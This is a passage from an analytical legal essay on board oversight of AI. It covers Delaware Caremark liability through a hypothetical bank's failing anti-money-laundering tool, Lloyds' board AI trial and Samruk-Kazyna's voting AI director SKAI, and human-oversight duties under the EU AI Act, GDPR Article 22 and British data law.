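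Matera's most useful idea is the secondary warning sign, a sign that the monitoring system itself is failing. Examples include a fall in alerts, a model whose accuracy declines as conditions change, and complaints or regulators' inquiries that do not match what the system reports. An alert total that stays level for no clear reason can also be a sign. At Merrow, the tool raises about 2,000 alerts on a million payments a quarter, or 0.2%. If payments rose to 1.25 million and the rate held, the bank would expect 2,500 alerts. If the total stayed at 2,000, a committee that saw only the number of alerts would think nothing had changed. But the shortfall of 500 would need an explanation, because if alerts arose independently, chance would usually move the total by only about 50 (the square root of 2,500). Real alerts come in clusters and so vary more than this, and there may be an innocent explanation,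 such as safer new customers.

A clearer example is the employers' complaints, on page 143 of Merrow's board pack, that their names were being misused. A director who read them and knew that the tool was treating the new accounts' payments as wages would have a reason to doubt the tool, even though it had raised no alert. The complaints would also come close to meeting Zurn's test, because they suggested illegality and concerned the payments that caused the harm.

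It is unclear how a court would treat a weaker warning sign. A month before the door plug blew off, a report for Boeing's directors showed that staff had made fewer reports than in the previous year through Speak Up, the company's channel for safety concerns. Staff might have had fewer concerns or become afraid to raise them. Zurn mentioned the fall only in a footnote, as an example of the updates directors received. The shareholders had not tied retaliation to the door plug, so the ruling does not settle what a fall in reports means, but a flat line on a dashboard is unlikely to persuade a Delaware judge by itself.

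*Stone* also helps less than Matera suggests. Matera presents it as a case about failing to respond to repeated violations, but the shareholders had conceded that there were no red flags. The wording of the duty offers better support. Directors breach it if they consciously stop monitoring their reporting system and so disable themselves from learning about problems. Ignoring clear signs that the system no longer detects problems could fit that description.

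### When the tool never raises a warning

Merrow's directors received no warning about the 360 laundering payments that never raised an alert, so they could not have consciously disregarded one. Matera argues that holding directors liable anyway would turn the duty into one of ordinary care. The result is awkward, because a tool that misses more crimes gives directors fewer red flags and so makes it harder to sue them for ignoring one.

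A recent case suggests a limit to this protection. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes a September 2025 ruling about the failed drug company Teligent. The court dismissed the claim that directors had ignored red flags, because managers had not fully informed them. But that lack of information helped support a second claim, that the board had no adequate reporting system. The court allowed this claim because the directors had left managers to choose what to report.

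By analogy, a board could have the same trouble if a tool determines what it hears and it has no other source of information and no rule about what must reach it. Merrow's directors are in a better position because they have an audit committee, a quarterly paper and a manager who answers questions. Shareholders would have to argue that a system that reports only on what it has already detected is no real system, and that argument would be hard to win under *Stone*. On the facts so far, and leaving page 143 aside, Merrow's directors would probably escape liability even though the laundering continued.

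The tool's opacity may also help the directors. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that it can be hard to diagnose what went wrong with a black-box system after an incident. They see this mainly as a problem for the company, which has to reassure regulators and courts. But shareholders also have to connect an ignored warning to the harm that followed, and they will struggle to do so if nobody can reconstruct why the tool scored the payments as it did.

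Delaware law gives a board some incentive not to test its tool, because a test that revealed the 360 missed payments would create a red flag where there had been none. The incentive is limited because Delaware courts protect directors who respond honestly to bad news, even when the response is slow or fails. Directors who commission a test and act on it have excellent evidence of good faith. Receiving the result and doing nothing is dangerous. Turning down a test in order not to know is also dangerous, because an email saying so would be close to direct proof of bad faith. The law puts the least pressure on directors who never think of testing, and a bank regulator has more reason than a Delaware shareholder to press them.

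### Who stands behind the output

Directors sued over a failure usually say they relied on other people. Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* makes directors "fully protected in relying in good faith" on the company's records and on information from its officers, employees and board committees. The same protection covers information from any other person the company selected with reasonable care, if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise.

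Raw AI output does not fit easily into this list because, as Goodwin noted, nobody is accountable for it. It is also hard to treat as a company record, because it is not subject to the controls that make records reliable. Goodwin advises directors to test such output and treat it as one input among several. The firm cites no Delaware decision on the point, and a court could see it differently.

The argument is strongest for a director who asks a chatbot about a takeover the night before a meeting. It is weaker for Merrow's alert log, which the bank creates every day, stores under its own controls and shows to regulators. A court might well call that a company record. But the log would be a reliable record only of the alerts the tool raised, not of the payments the tool should have flagged but missed. The company that sells the tool might also qualify as an expert "person", because Section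 141 requires directors to be natural persons but does not use that phrase for experts. Even then, the company's general assurance that the product works would not make every score an expert opinion.

Directors have a safer argument for relying on information when it comes to them through a person. In an October 2026 article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the lawyers Michael Peregrine and Aaron Sorensen trace the right of reliance to the board's power to delegate daily responsibility to management. On that reasoning, a manager who presents an AI-assisted report should take responsibility for its contents, as they would for a report by junior staff.

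Merrow's compliance manager signed the quarterly paper, so its directors could say that they had relied on an employee. But the manager had only compared the figures with the tool's dashboard. If the directors did not know this, the defence would probably hold. If they knew that the signature confirmed only that the figures had been copied accurately, they would find it harder to claim that they relied on the manager's judgment in good faith. Matera adds that directors should revisit their reliance from time to time. Here, they could ask the manager which conclusions rest on something other than the tool. If the answer was "none", it would be useful to record that in the minutes, provided that the board then acted on it.

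Goodwin counts the board's own AI tools as part of the board's reporting system, so it calls an ungoverned tool "a gap in that system". The firm wants boards to apply to themselves the discipline they expect of management, with approved tools, defined controls and periodic review. At Merrow, this would cover both the anti-money-laundering tool and any tool the directors use to summarise its reports.

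This advice is sensible, but directors who read it as a forecast of liability will overestimate their legal risk. A gap in a reporting system is much less serious than an utter failure to have one, and a director who trusts a poor summary is usually careless rather than disloyal. Periodic review can also become circular. If the company secretary asks the summarising tool to check its own earlier summaries and reports a high score, the board has reviewed the tool without learning whether it leaves things out.

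### Could a board be at fault for not using AI?

Other advice encourages boards to use AI. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* describes boards as relying almost exclusively on management for operating data. If AI lets directors search that data themselves, a board that refuses to use it may seem content to know only what managers tell it. Goodwin makes a milder case. It expects a working knowledge of AI to become part of effective board service and thinks directors who use AI well can depend less on how managers present information. Some Australian scholars have even raised a possible duty to use it.

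*How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) tells boards to weigh "the risk of not moving boldly enough". It is mainly about using AI to grow the business rather than to monitor it. It also cites a survey by Salesforce, which sells AI agents, in which 74% of finance chiefs expected such agents to transform their business model. Law firms have an interest too, since boards that adopt AI need policies, contracts and advice. This does not make them wrong, but boards should know that many of the people urging them to move quickly, including those who also urge care, sell related products or services.

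In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, Enriques and Zetzsche dispute the prediction that technology can permanently solve corporate governance problems. They focus on how conflicts between managers and owners reappear in the technology. Someone still has to choose the tool, its data and its settings, and in most companies that person is a manager. A board that adopted Merrow's tool to depend less on management would still depend on whoever set the threshold.

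Delaware directors can also reply, more simply, that the oversight duty "does not demand omniscience", a phrase Zurn repeats, and that they have wide discretion over how to design their monitoring. A board that relies on experienced investigators and declines to buy AI has made a business decision. Even if that decision was bad and most competitors had decided otherwise, shareholders would still lack evidence of bad faith.

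The position would change if Merrow had no AI and its internal auditors told the board that its investigators were finding only 40 of every 400 laundering payments, while a tool on trial found 300. The directors could reject the tool for good reasons, such as its cost or the number of innocent customers it flagged, and hire more investigators instead. If they neither adopted the tool nor hired more investigators, and never returned to the subject, shareholders could say that the directors knew their monitoring was failing and did nothing.

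## AI inside the boardroom at Lloyds and Samruk-Kazyna

Most boards that use AI give it no formal role. Lloyds Banking Group, a large British bank, is trying out a specialist AI tool that helps its executives and directors prepare for meetings but has no vote. Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds Kazakhstan's stakes in its biggest state companies, has made an AI system called SKAI a voting member of its board. SKAI's vote creates the harder legal problem, but the circularity problem depends more on where each tool gets its information and who else in the organisation uses it.

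### What Lloyds has confirmed

According to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), Lloyds in April 2026 became the first company in the FTSE 100 index of the largest London-listed companies to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. The bank's corporate governance director, Nicola Putland, described this more modestly, telling Retail Banker International that Lloyds was "trialling AI tools" so that its people could analyse material faster and consider more points of view before meetings.

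The other details come from press reports and from the vendor, Board Intelligence, which also helped write the Chartered Governance Institute's guidance on board packs. According to the press reports, executives and directors use the tool to review confidential papers, plan agendas and check their decisions for bias. For now, it mainly helps executives prepare. Pippa Begg, who runs Board Intelligence, says it could reduce "human bias" in decisions such as takeovers and help assess the performance of executives and employees. Quinn adds in *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First* that the tool is supposed to strengthen oversight of risk and compliance. Putland's statement does not confirm any of these benefits.

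Quinn also reports that the tool works in a controlled environment with strict access controls. These protect the bank's secrets but do not make a summary accurate. Neither Putland's statement nor the press coverage explains which directors have access, whether executives and directors work in separate areas, how long the bank keeps a log of their questions, or whether anyone has tested how often the tool leaves out something important. Lloyds may have good answers on all of these points.

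Whether the two groups work separately matters most for the circularity problem. Suppose an executive drafts a paper on a takeover and asks the tool what objections directors might raise. The night before the meeting, a director asks the same tool what she should ask about the takeover. She gets much the same list, and the executive has already prepared answers. The minutes would record a searching discussion, even though the tool had suggested the director's questions and helped the executive prepare for them.

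Brian Stafford, who runs the board-software company Diligent, told Birchall that some executives are experimenting with digital replicas of their colleagues to practise difficult boardroom discussions. A director's follow-up question is weaker evidence of her own judgment if managers have already practised with a replica of her.

If Lloyds took up Begg's suggestion about assessing performance, executives could use the tool to improve the papers it would later use to help judge their performance. Using the tool this way would go much further than summarising board packs, and the bank has not said it plans to do so.

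### Advisers that observe and object

The best-known forerunner is Aiden Insight, an AI system from the Abu Dhabi company G42. International Holding Company, the Emirati investment group, made it a board observer in early 2024. It follows live discussions, picks out themes and offers analysis and recommendations, but it cannot vote. Its tasks include risk assessment and "ethical and compliance monitoring", according to a company description quoted by the International Bar Association. A board that relied on Aiden for both tasks would face the circularity problem even without giving it a vote, because the same system would advise on decisions and check whether they complied with the rules.

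Begg expects that directors will eventually use Board Intelligence's tool during meetings, where it might "almost interrupt" to warn them that they are falling into a trap. She calls giving AI a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

Some evidence suggests that this kind of interruption helps. The International Bar Association describes an experiment at the Austrian company Giesswein, where researchers brought AI into executive meetings. The AI was most useful for breaking habits of thought and slowing decisions down enough for people to reflect, and it worked only when people questioned its output. One company's executive meetings are a small basis for general advice, but the finding fits a use that Stafford describes, in which a director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks AI to argue against every deal. The other directors know the AI was told to object, so they are less likely to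 mistake its objections for a verdict.

An AI adviser can sway more votes than an AI director could cast. Suppose seven directors read the same AI briefing before a vote, and each has a 20% chance of changing her mind because of it. The briefing would change 1.4 votes on average (7 × 0.2), while an AI director would have only one. The minutes would attribute all seven votes to people. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a fund-services firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, says some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. In that situation, advising is very close to voting.

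### What boards say about the limits

In a survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make as AI improves. Board Intelligence, which ran the survey, sells AI to boards, so it has an interest in presenting the question as urgent. "Actively reviewing" could also mean anything from a list of decisions reserved for people to a single conversation.

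The use of AI for board work is more common than rules governing it. Most directors in Corporate Board Member's American survey and Kragh's Norwegian one had used AI for board work, but few companies in Deloitte's survey expected a person to check the output. The surveys had different questions and respondents, so they cannot show what share of boards has a policy that works.

The International Bar Association also cites a study by SAP, which sells AI products, in which about 74% of executives trusted AI's business advice more than advice from colleagues or friends. If directors feel the same way, a board may follow an AI adviser's recommendations even if the AI has no vote.

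### How SKAI joined the board

Samruk-Kazyna controls Kazakhstan's railways, its electricity grid and much of its oil, gas and uranium. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev puts its assets at $96 billion, according to *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026). The government is the sole shareholder and elects the board, which Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chairs.

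The government removed a director on 25 September 2025, leaving six people on the board, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (KASE, 2025). SKAI joined the next day. The fund told the exchange that the government had elected SKAI as an independent director, according to *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025), an analysis for the law firm Unicase.

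The fund presented SKAI to Tokayev at a technology forum on 2 October. In Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, called the appointment "a quantum leap" in which "technology and people are starting to make decisions together". SKAI's appointment may not have been the first of its kind in the world, as the International Bar Association reports that a Hong Kong venture-capital fund gave an AI system called Vital a vote on investments in the 2010s.

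SKAI attended its first meeting on 17 October. Bektenov had raised the fund's instructions to support Kazakh manufacturers, and SKAI supplied the figures. Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) reports that purchases from these manufacturers had risen by 75% in nine months, to 721 billion tenge, under 7,227 contracts with 497 producers. Zhakupov later said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at the meeting, but he did not say how it voted or whether its vote affected any result.

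An attentive director could have asked several questions about those figures. The fund's account lists 414 contracts with 516 producers for the same months of 2024. Because that is fewer contracts than producers, someone probably dropped a digit, though the mistake may be the press office's rather than SKAI's. The number of producers also fell while spending rose. And SKAI's forecast that the fund would far exceed its annual plan took into account locomotives from a "domestic manufacturer" owned by Wabtec, an American company. The fund reported that directors asked about project performance, but reported no questions about SKAI's figures.

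By the time of Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, SKAI had taken part in six board meetings. The official description had become more cautious by June 2026, when the fund's railway subsidiary filed a draft listing document in Hong Kong. The draft's chapter on the fund, *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis" and lists it separately from the four independent directors. Companies word listing documents carefully because investors may sue if they are misled, but this draft omits Nurlan Baibazarov, whom the government had elected to the board in April.

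### Eight directors, seven of them human

Official sources count SKAI as a board member but not as an independent director. KASE's May notice, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), describes the board as "eight people". The fund's own list, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, also has eight members, but one of them is SKAI. Four of the seven people have the title "Independent Director", while SKAI is listed only as a "Member of the Board of Directors".

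The title matters because only independent directors may sit on the fund's audit committee, which oversees internal controls and its auditors' independence. If the fund still treated SKAI as independent, SKAI could in principle join the committee that checks the systems it belongs to. Independent directors would also make up 62.5% of the board (five of eight) instead of 50%, above the 60% maximum the fund's governance code recommends. The fund doesn't explain in its list why SKAI lost the title it had in 2025.

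Counting SKAI as an eighth board member can affect decisions. If the seven people split four to three and SKAI votes with the minority, the result is a tie, which the fund's rules on ties would have to settle. SKAI could also affect whether a meeting is valid. If at least half the members have to take part, three people would be too few on a board of seven, but three people and SKAI would be enough on a board of eight. Anyone who later argued that SKAI was never a lawful director would need to know how many of the other members took part and how they voted.

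### The legal dispute

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies states that "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person". Most countries have similar rules, according to the International Bar Association, although Britain requires only that every company have at least one director who is a natural person.

When an association of minority shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund cited a separate law about the fund itself, under which its board consists of a chairperson and members "elected by the Fund's sole shareholder". Ospanov replies that this provision establishes who elects the directors, not who is eligible. The fund's law has no eligibility rules of its own, and it applies general company law wherever it doesn't provide otherwise. If the power to elect directors overrode the rule about natural persons, the government could presumably elect another company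 to the board.

Ospanov has the better argument, and the fund's own website supports it. On the page listing its directors, the fund says it sets the criteria for selecting them, including the independent ones, in line with the law on joint-stock companies. A fund that follows that law when choosing directors cannot easily treat the law's most basic requirement as irrelevant.

Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. The regulator does not appear to have published a statement, so it is unclear which provision it thinks was breached or whether it intends to act. An official finding with reasons would be much stronger evidence of a breach than a second-hand report of the regulator's view.

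A court may never decide the question because, on Ospanov's account, only certain directors and shareholders can challenge a board decision. A director can do so if the board broke the required procedure and the director was absent or voted against the decision. A shareholder can do so if an unlawful decision harmed the shareholder or the company, but the fund's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI. On this account, outside investors would have no right to challenge the board's decisions, though they have good reason to worry about them because they include large borrowings, share sales and acquisitions. Ospanov advises these investors to seek written promises of compensation in case a court later annuls a decision because of SKAI's part in it.

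Directors may sometimes cast absentee votes by sending in a signed ballot, but SKAI cannot sign one. Someone would have to sign for it, and the law forbids directors from delegating their functions. People also have to upload SKAI's papers and configure its participation in meetings. Ospanov suggests that all of this could count as delegation, which would shift the dispute from what SKAI is to who has been using its vote.

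### The same system collects the data

SKAI is also the name of a larger set of tools that Samruk-Kazyna uses to run its companies. One tool, SKAI Data, collects the companies' production and financial figures. Others assist staff with procurement, finance, investments, safety and legal work, and the annual report also lists risk management. The fund plans to combine all the assistants into one.

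A future investment decision could therefore pass through SKAI several times. SKAI Data would collect a power company's figures and flag anything unusual. Managers would use SKAI assistants to prepare the financial case and assess the legal risks. The board, including the digital director, would then vote on the proposal. If SKAI Data recorded a late project as on schedule, the error could carry through to the proposal and the vote with no discrepancy between stages. The fund has not made clear whether the digital director uses SKAI Data or the same underlying model as the assistants. If they are separate, the risk is smaller than the shared name suggests.

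The fund wants AI to do more of this work. In the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*, Zhakupov set out a plan for AI to take part in 70% of management decisions within two years. Each of the fund's companies also has a target to use AI to raise operating profit before interest, taxes and similar charges by 5% in 2026. Someone will have to estimate how much of any increase came from AI. If a SKAI tool makes that estimate and the digital director votes on the results, the fund will be relying partly on AI to judge how much AI has raised profit.

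Samruk-Energy was one of the first four companies to connect to SKAI Data. The company's chief executive lost his job in October 2026 over slow investment projects and poor control of construction deadlines, according to Наша Газета's *Шокирующая декларация Жакупова и критика "левобережных"* (2026), a Russian-language news report. A week later, at a board meeting, Bektenov criticised the fund's management for missing project deadlines. SKAI Data may have flagged the delays early, or it may never have tracked construction dates. Without SKAI Data's records, outsiders can't tell whether Bektenov acted on its warnings or learned of the delays another way.

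### What "independent" could mean

In company law, an independent director is someone without ties to the company that might bias their judgment. SKAI is a product of the fund and runs on a supercomputer operated by Kazakhtelecom, one of the companies the fund oversees. People have to set it up before it can take part in a meeting. A human director who depended on the fund in these ways would be unlikely to pass an independence check.

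Samruk-Kazyna claims that the "accuracy and independence" of SKAI's analysis greatly reduce "the influence of the human factor". SKAI has no career to protect and no reason to flatter the prime minister, which is an advantage on a board that the prime minister chairs. But the people who choose SKAI's instructions and documents still influence it. If they work for the chief executive, whom the board supervises, the chief executive has influence over one of the board's eight votes. The fund has not named these people in its public descriptions of SKAI or explained whom they report to.

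Independence can also mean noticing what the other directors miss. The fund gave SKAI material on everything the board had considered since 2008. This should help it spot a proposal that conflicts with an earlier decision, but it may be less useful where the board has been wrong all along. Ак Жайык's *«Встал не на те рельсы и поехал в обратную сторону»*, another Russian-language report, says that in December 2026 Tokayev, citing the state audit chamber, said the fund had removed unmet goals from its development plan. A system that compared the fund's results with the edited plan would find no missed goals. To detect the removals, it would need the earlier versions of the plan and a reason to compare them.

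Merrow Bank, the invented bank whose tool mistakes laundering payments for wages, would gain nothing by putting that tool on its audit committee. Suppose the three human members are about to accept the quarterly report that monitoring is effective, and the tool casts a fourth vote in favour. It would vote that way whether or not it had missed laundering, because any payments it mistook for wages while monitoring, it would mistake for wages again when voting. Its vote would add to the majority recorded in the minutes without giving the committee any more reason to believe the report.

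SKAI is easier to check than a human director in one respect. Testers could give it the same proposal twice, once with management's recommendation and once with the opposite recommendation, and see whether its vote changed. They could repeat this hundreds of times without SKAI remembering earlier trials. If its vote usually followed the recommendation, it would add little beyond another vote for management. If its vote changed with the facts but not with the recommendation, the fund would have some evidence that SKAI judges proposals on their merits. The account of SKAI in the fund's annual report describes no such test.

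### After the arrests

On 11 November 2026 Kazakhstan's anti-corruption service detained Zhakupov, who had introduced SKAI, and the head of the national railway on suspicion of a corruption offence. The authorities have released few details, and no public information connects SKAI to the case. Nobody has shown that any of SKAI's data would have revealed wrongdoing, so it would be unfair to conclude that SKAI failed to detect it.

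A week later Bektenov called for stronger boards, audit committees and risk committees (Наша Газета, *Нового председателя правления "Самрук-Казыны" назначат в ближайшее время, заявил премьер-министр Казахстана*, 2026). On 1 December the government made Zhenis Kassymbek the fund's new chief executive. Tokayev complained the same day of ineffective boards and said Kazakhstan should develop its own AI technology (Kemelova, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, 2026). He also pointed out that the fund writes its own procurement rules, makes the purchases and checks its own compliance, which he called a clear conflict of interest. The same objection applies to an AI system that helps managers make decisions and then votes on them.

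None of these announcements appears to change SKAI's position. Kassymbek runs the fund but does not choose its directors, so removing SKAI would be up to the government. Tokayev has given officials until about the end of December to propose reforms to the fund, which could include removing SKAI, making it a non-voting adviser or changing the law to permit its vote.

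## Human oversight under European and British law

European and British law on AI oversight mainly protects the people an AI system affects, such as loan applicants and job candidates. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires human oversight of certain AI systems. Data-protection law in the EU and Britain gives people rights when a machine makes an important decision about them without real human involvement. These duties generally fall on companies rather than individual directors, but a board that wants to show its company complies has to know what the law counts as oversight.

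### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside safety assessment. The others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, employment, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the list with examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

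Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose that its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Annex III does not mention summarising board papers, so a tool sold only for that would usually not be high-risk, even if directors relied on it to approve a billion-euro takeover.

The same tool could become high-risk if the board used it to judge people. The vendor of the Lloyds tool has suggested that the tool could help assess executives' performance, and the European Commission's draft treats worker evaluation, promotion and pay as high-risk uses. If a nominations committee asked a general chatbot to rank candidates for chief executive, the company might take on a provider's duties. The Commission warns that anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take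 on these duties.

Tools that score people for mortgages or rank job applicants are high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. The Commission gives the example of a hiring tool that gives recruiters a "top 5 candidates" list. They are free to override it, but the ranking is still a main input to their decision. Review by the board would not change the classification either, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose.

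Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The exemption could cover a tool that sorts university applications by level of course. It excludes profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or finances, so it could not cover a tool that scores the applicants. Providers decide whether their systems qualify, under the supervision of national authorities.

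The list leaves out much of what a bank's directors see. They are most likely to examine individual loans when the borrower is a large company, but tools that score companies are not high-risk. They see consumer loans mostly as totals. According to the draft, anti-money-laundering tools are usually outside Annex III too, unless they also assess creditworthiness. If Merrow Bank were in the EU, the Act's oversight duties would therefore probably not apply to the tool that missed the laundering payments.

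Suppose Merrow also buys an AI tool to score mortgage applicants. That tool would be high-risk. The Commission treats connected systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual, but it does not classify a tool as high-risk if it only monitors loans the bank has already granted. A separate tool that wrote the board's quarterly report on mortgage scoring would probably not be high-risk either, because the bank would already have decided on the applications. The Act would then regulate the scoring tool but not the tool directors used to check how well those decisions had turned out.

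### Postponed dates and missing standards

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before a cut-off date will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, technical specifications that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. The Commission requested these standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The only standard published by then covered quality management at AI providers. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission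 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies develop these standards.

The Commission also plans guidelines on meeting the high-risk requirements, since its May draft covers only classification. So a company preparing now has no harmonised standard for showing that its human oversight works. A vendor's certificate under the quality-management standard could help show that the vendor is well organised, but it would not show that Merrow's staff notice when the mortgage tool is wrong.

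### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording of the main oversight rule. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
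- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The second item requires awareness of automation bias, but making reviewers aware of the bias is easier than helping them resist it. A provider could put a warning in the manual, and Merrow could keep a course certificate for each reviewer. A reviewer with only a few minutes for each file might remember the course and still accept the score. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers does too little about design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

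If a reviewer can reverse a mortgage refusal on screen but has to explain every reversal to a sales manager, she has less power to override decisions than the software appears to give her. Merrow could show that the power was real by producing cases in which staff reversed a decision and the bank carried out the change.

### Oversight built into the system

The circularity problem enters the law through Article 14, which lets a provider use "either one or both" of two kinds of oversight measure. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as an on-screen warning that the tool's score is uncertain. It can also identify a measure for the deployer, the company using the system, to carry out, such as a rule that a manager must check certain cases.

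Recital 73, an explanatory passage in the Act, says that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*). Such limits help if a system might escape its controls, but they don't help if the controls make the same mistakes as the system.

Suppose Merrow's mortgage tool scores 10,000 applications and wrongly rejects 200 of them, mostly from self-employed people with irregular incomes. As a safeguard, the tool sends the 500 cases with the lowest confidence scores to human reviewers. But it gives high confidence scores to its decisions on irregular incomes, so only 10 of the 200 mistakes are among the 500. Even if the reviewers correct all 10, 190 people will still be wrongly rejected.

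The reviewers would have found about as many mistakes in 500 applications chosen at random, because 2% of all the decisions were wrong. Merrow could also have used the random sample to estimate the total number of mistakes. It could not have done this with the tool's selection, because nobody would know whether the tool's high-confidence cases contained more mistakes or fewer.

The Act requires deployers to use and monitor a system according to the provider's instructions, but it does not stop Merrow from adding a random sample. If the instructions are to watch a dashboard that the tool itself fills in, a manager could follow them and have a complete compliance file, yet still know nothing about the 190 applicants.

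### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

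Having two people check a match is a better safeguard than a confidence warning because they can compare the images themselves, without having to rely on the system's explanation of why the faces match. They still know that the system has proposed a match, so both may lean towards agreeing, and the second check adds less than it would if they started with no suggestion.

The Act's record-keeping rule, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, also requires logs for these systems to identify the people who verified a result. For other high-risk systems, it requires automatic logs that help with spotting risks and monitoring the system, but they don't have to name a reviewer. Merrow's mortgage log could therefore comply with Article 12 and still leave the bank unable to say who, if anyone, had looked at a particular refusal.

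### What a deployer must do and keep

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, Merrow would have to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It would also have to make sure any data it supplied was relevant and representative, and tell applicants it was using the system. If it had reason to think the system posed a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it would have to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

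The Act treats a bank as having met its duty to monitor the system if the bank complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial-services law. An inspector would therefore look for much of the evidence on Merrow's monitoring in its ordinary banking records rather than in a separate AI file.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, while banks keep them with their financial-services records. Six months may be too short for anyone who has to prove later what happened. A job applicant might learn a year after being rejected that a hiring tool had treated career breaks as a sign of unreliability. If the employer had kept its logs for only six months, it could no longer show what its reviewer had seen.

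*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that ordinary system logs are not enough for work that people and AI do together, because they record inputs, outputs, times and errors but often not whether anyone exercised oversight. It proposes also recording when authority passes between the system and a person, what happens at each oversight checkpoint, how people correct mistakes, and who owns the final decision. The paper presents this as a technical reading of Article 12, and regulators may not share it, but such records would still help a company prove its oversight.

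The IAPP, a professional body for people who work in privacy, reports that teams often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends instead naming the reviewer and recording their authority, what triggers an intervention, where problems go next, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Most of these records show only that Merrow has arranged for someone to intervene, but the last could show that someone did.

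### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the company must protect the person's interests, usually by letting them contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

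A company can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, so whether the article applies depends on what that person does. In *SCHUFA Holding*, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice considered SCHUFA, a German agency that calculated credit scores and sold them to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, but it would not disclose the details. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

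The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could have been unable to find out how the score worked, because the lender did not know and the agency denied having decided anything. Similarly, under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, a credit score can be high-risk even if a different company uses it.

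*SCHUFA* weakens the position of a company that only adds a person to the end of an automated process. If Merrow's staff almost always refused applicants with low scores, the bank would struggle to argue that its staff were making the decisions. The ruling sets no minimum rate at which staff must disagree with the tool, and a fixed rate would make little sense because staff should often agree with a good tool.

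At Merrow, people look at only 500 of the 10,000 applications. The other 9,500 applicants get a decision with no human involvement, so Article 22 would apply to any whom the bank refused.

### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law moved from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Companies must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. British courts may consider *SCHUFA* but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

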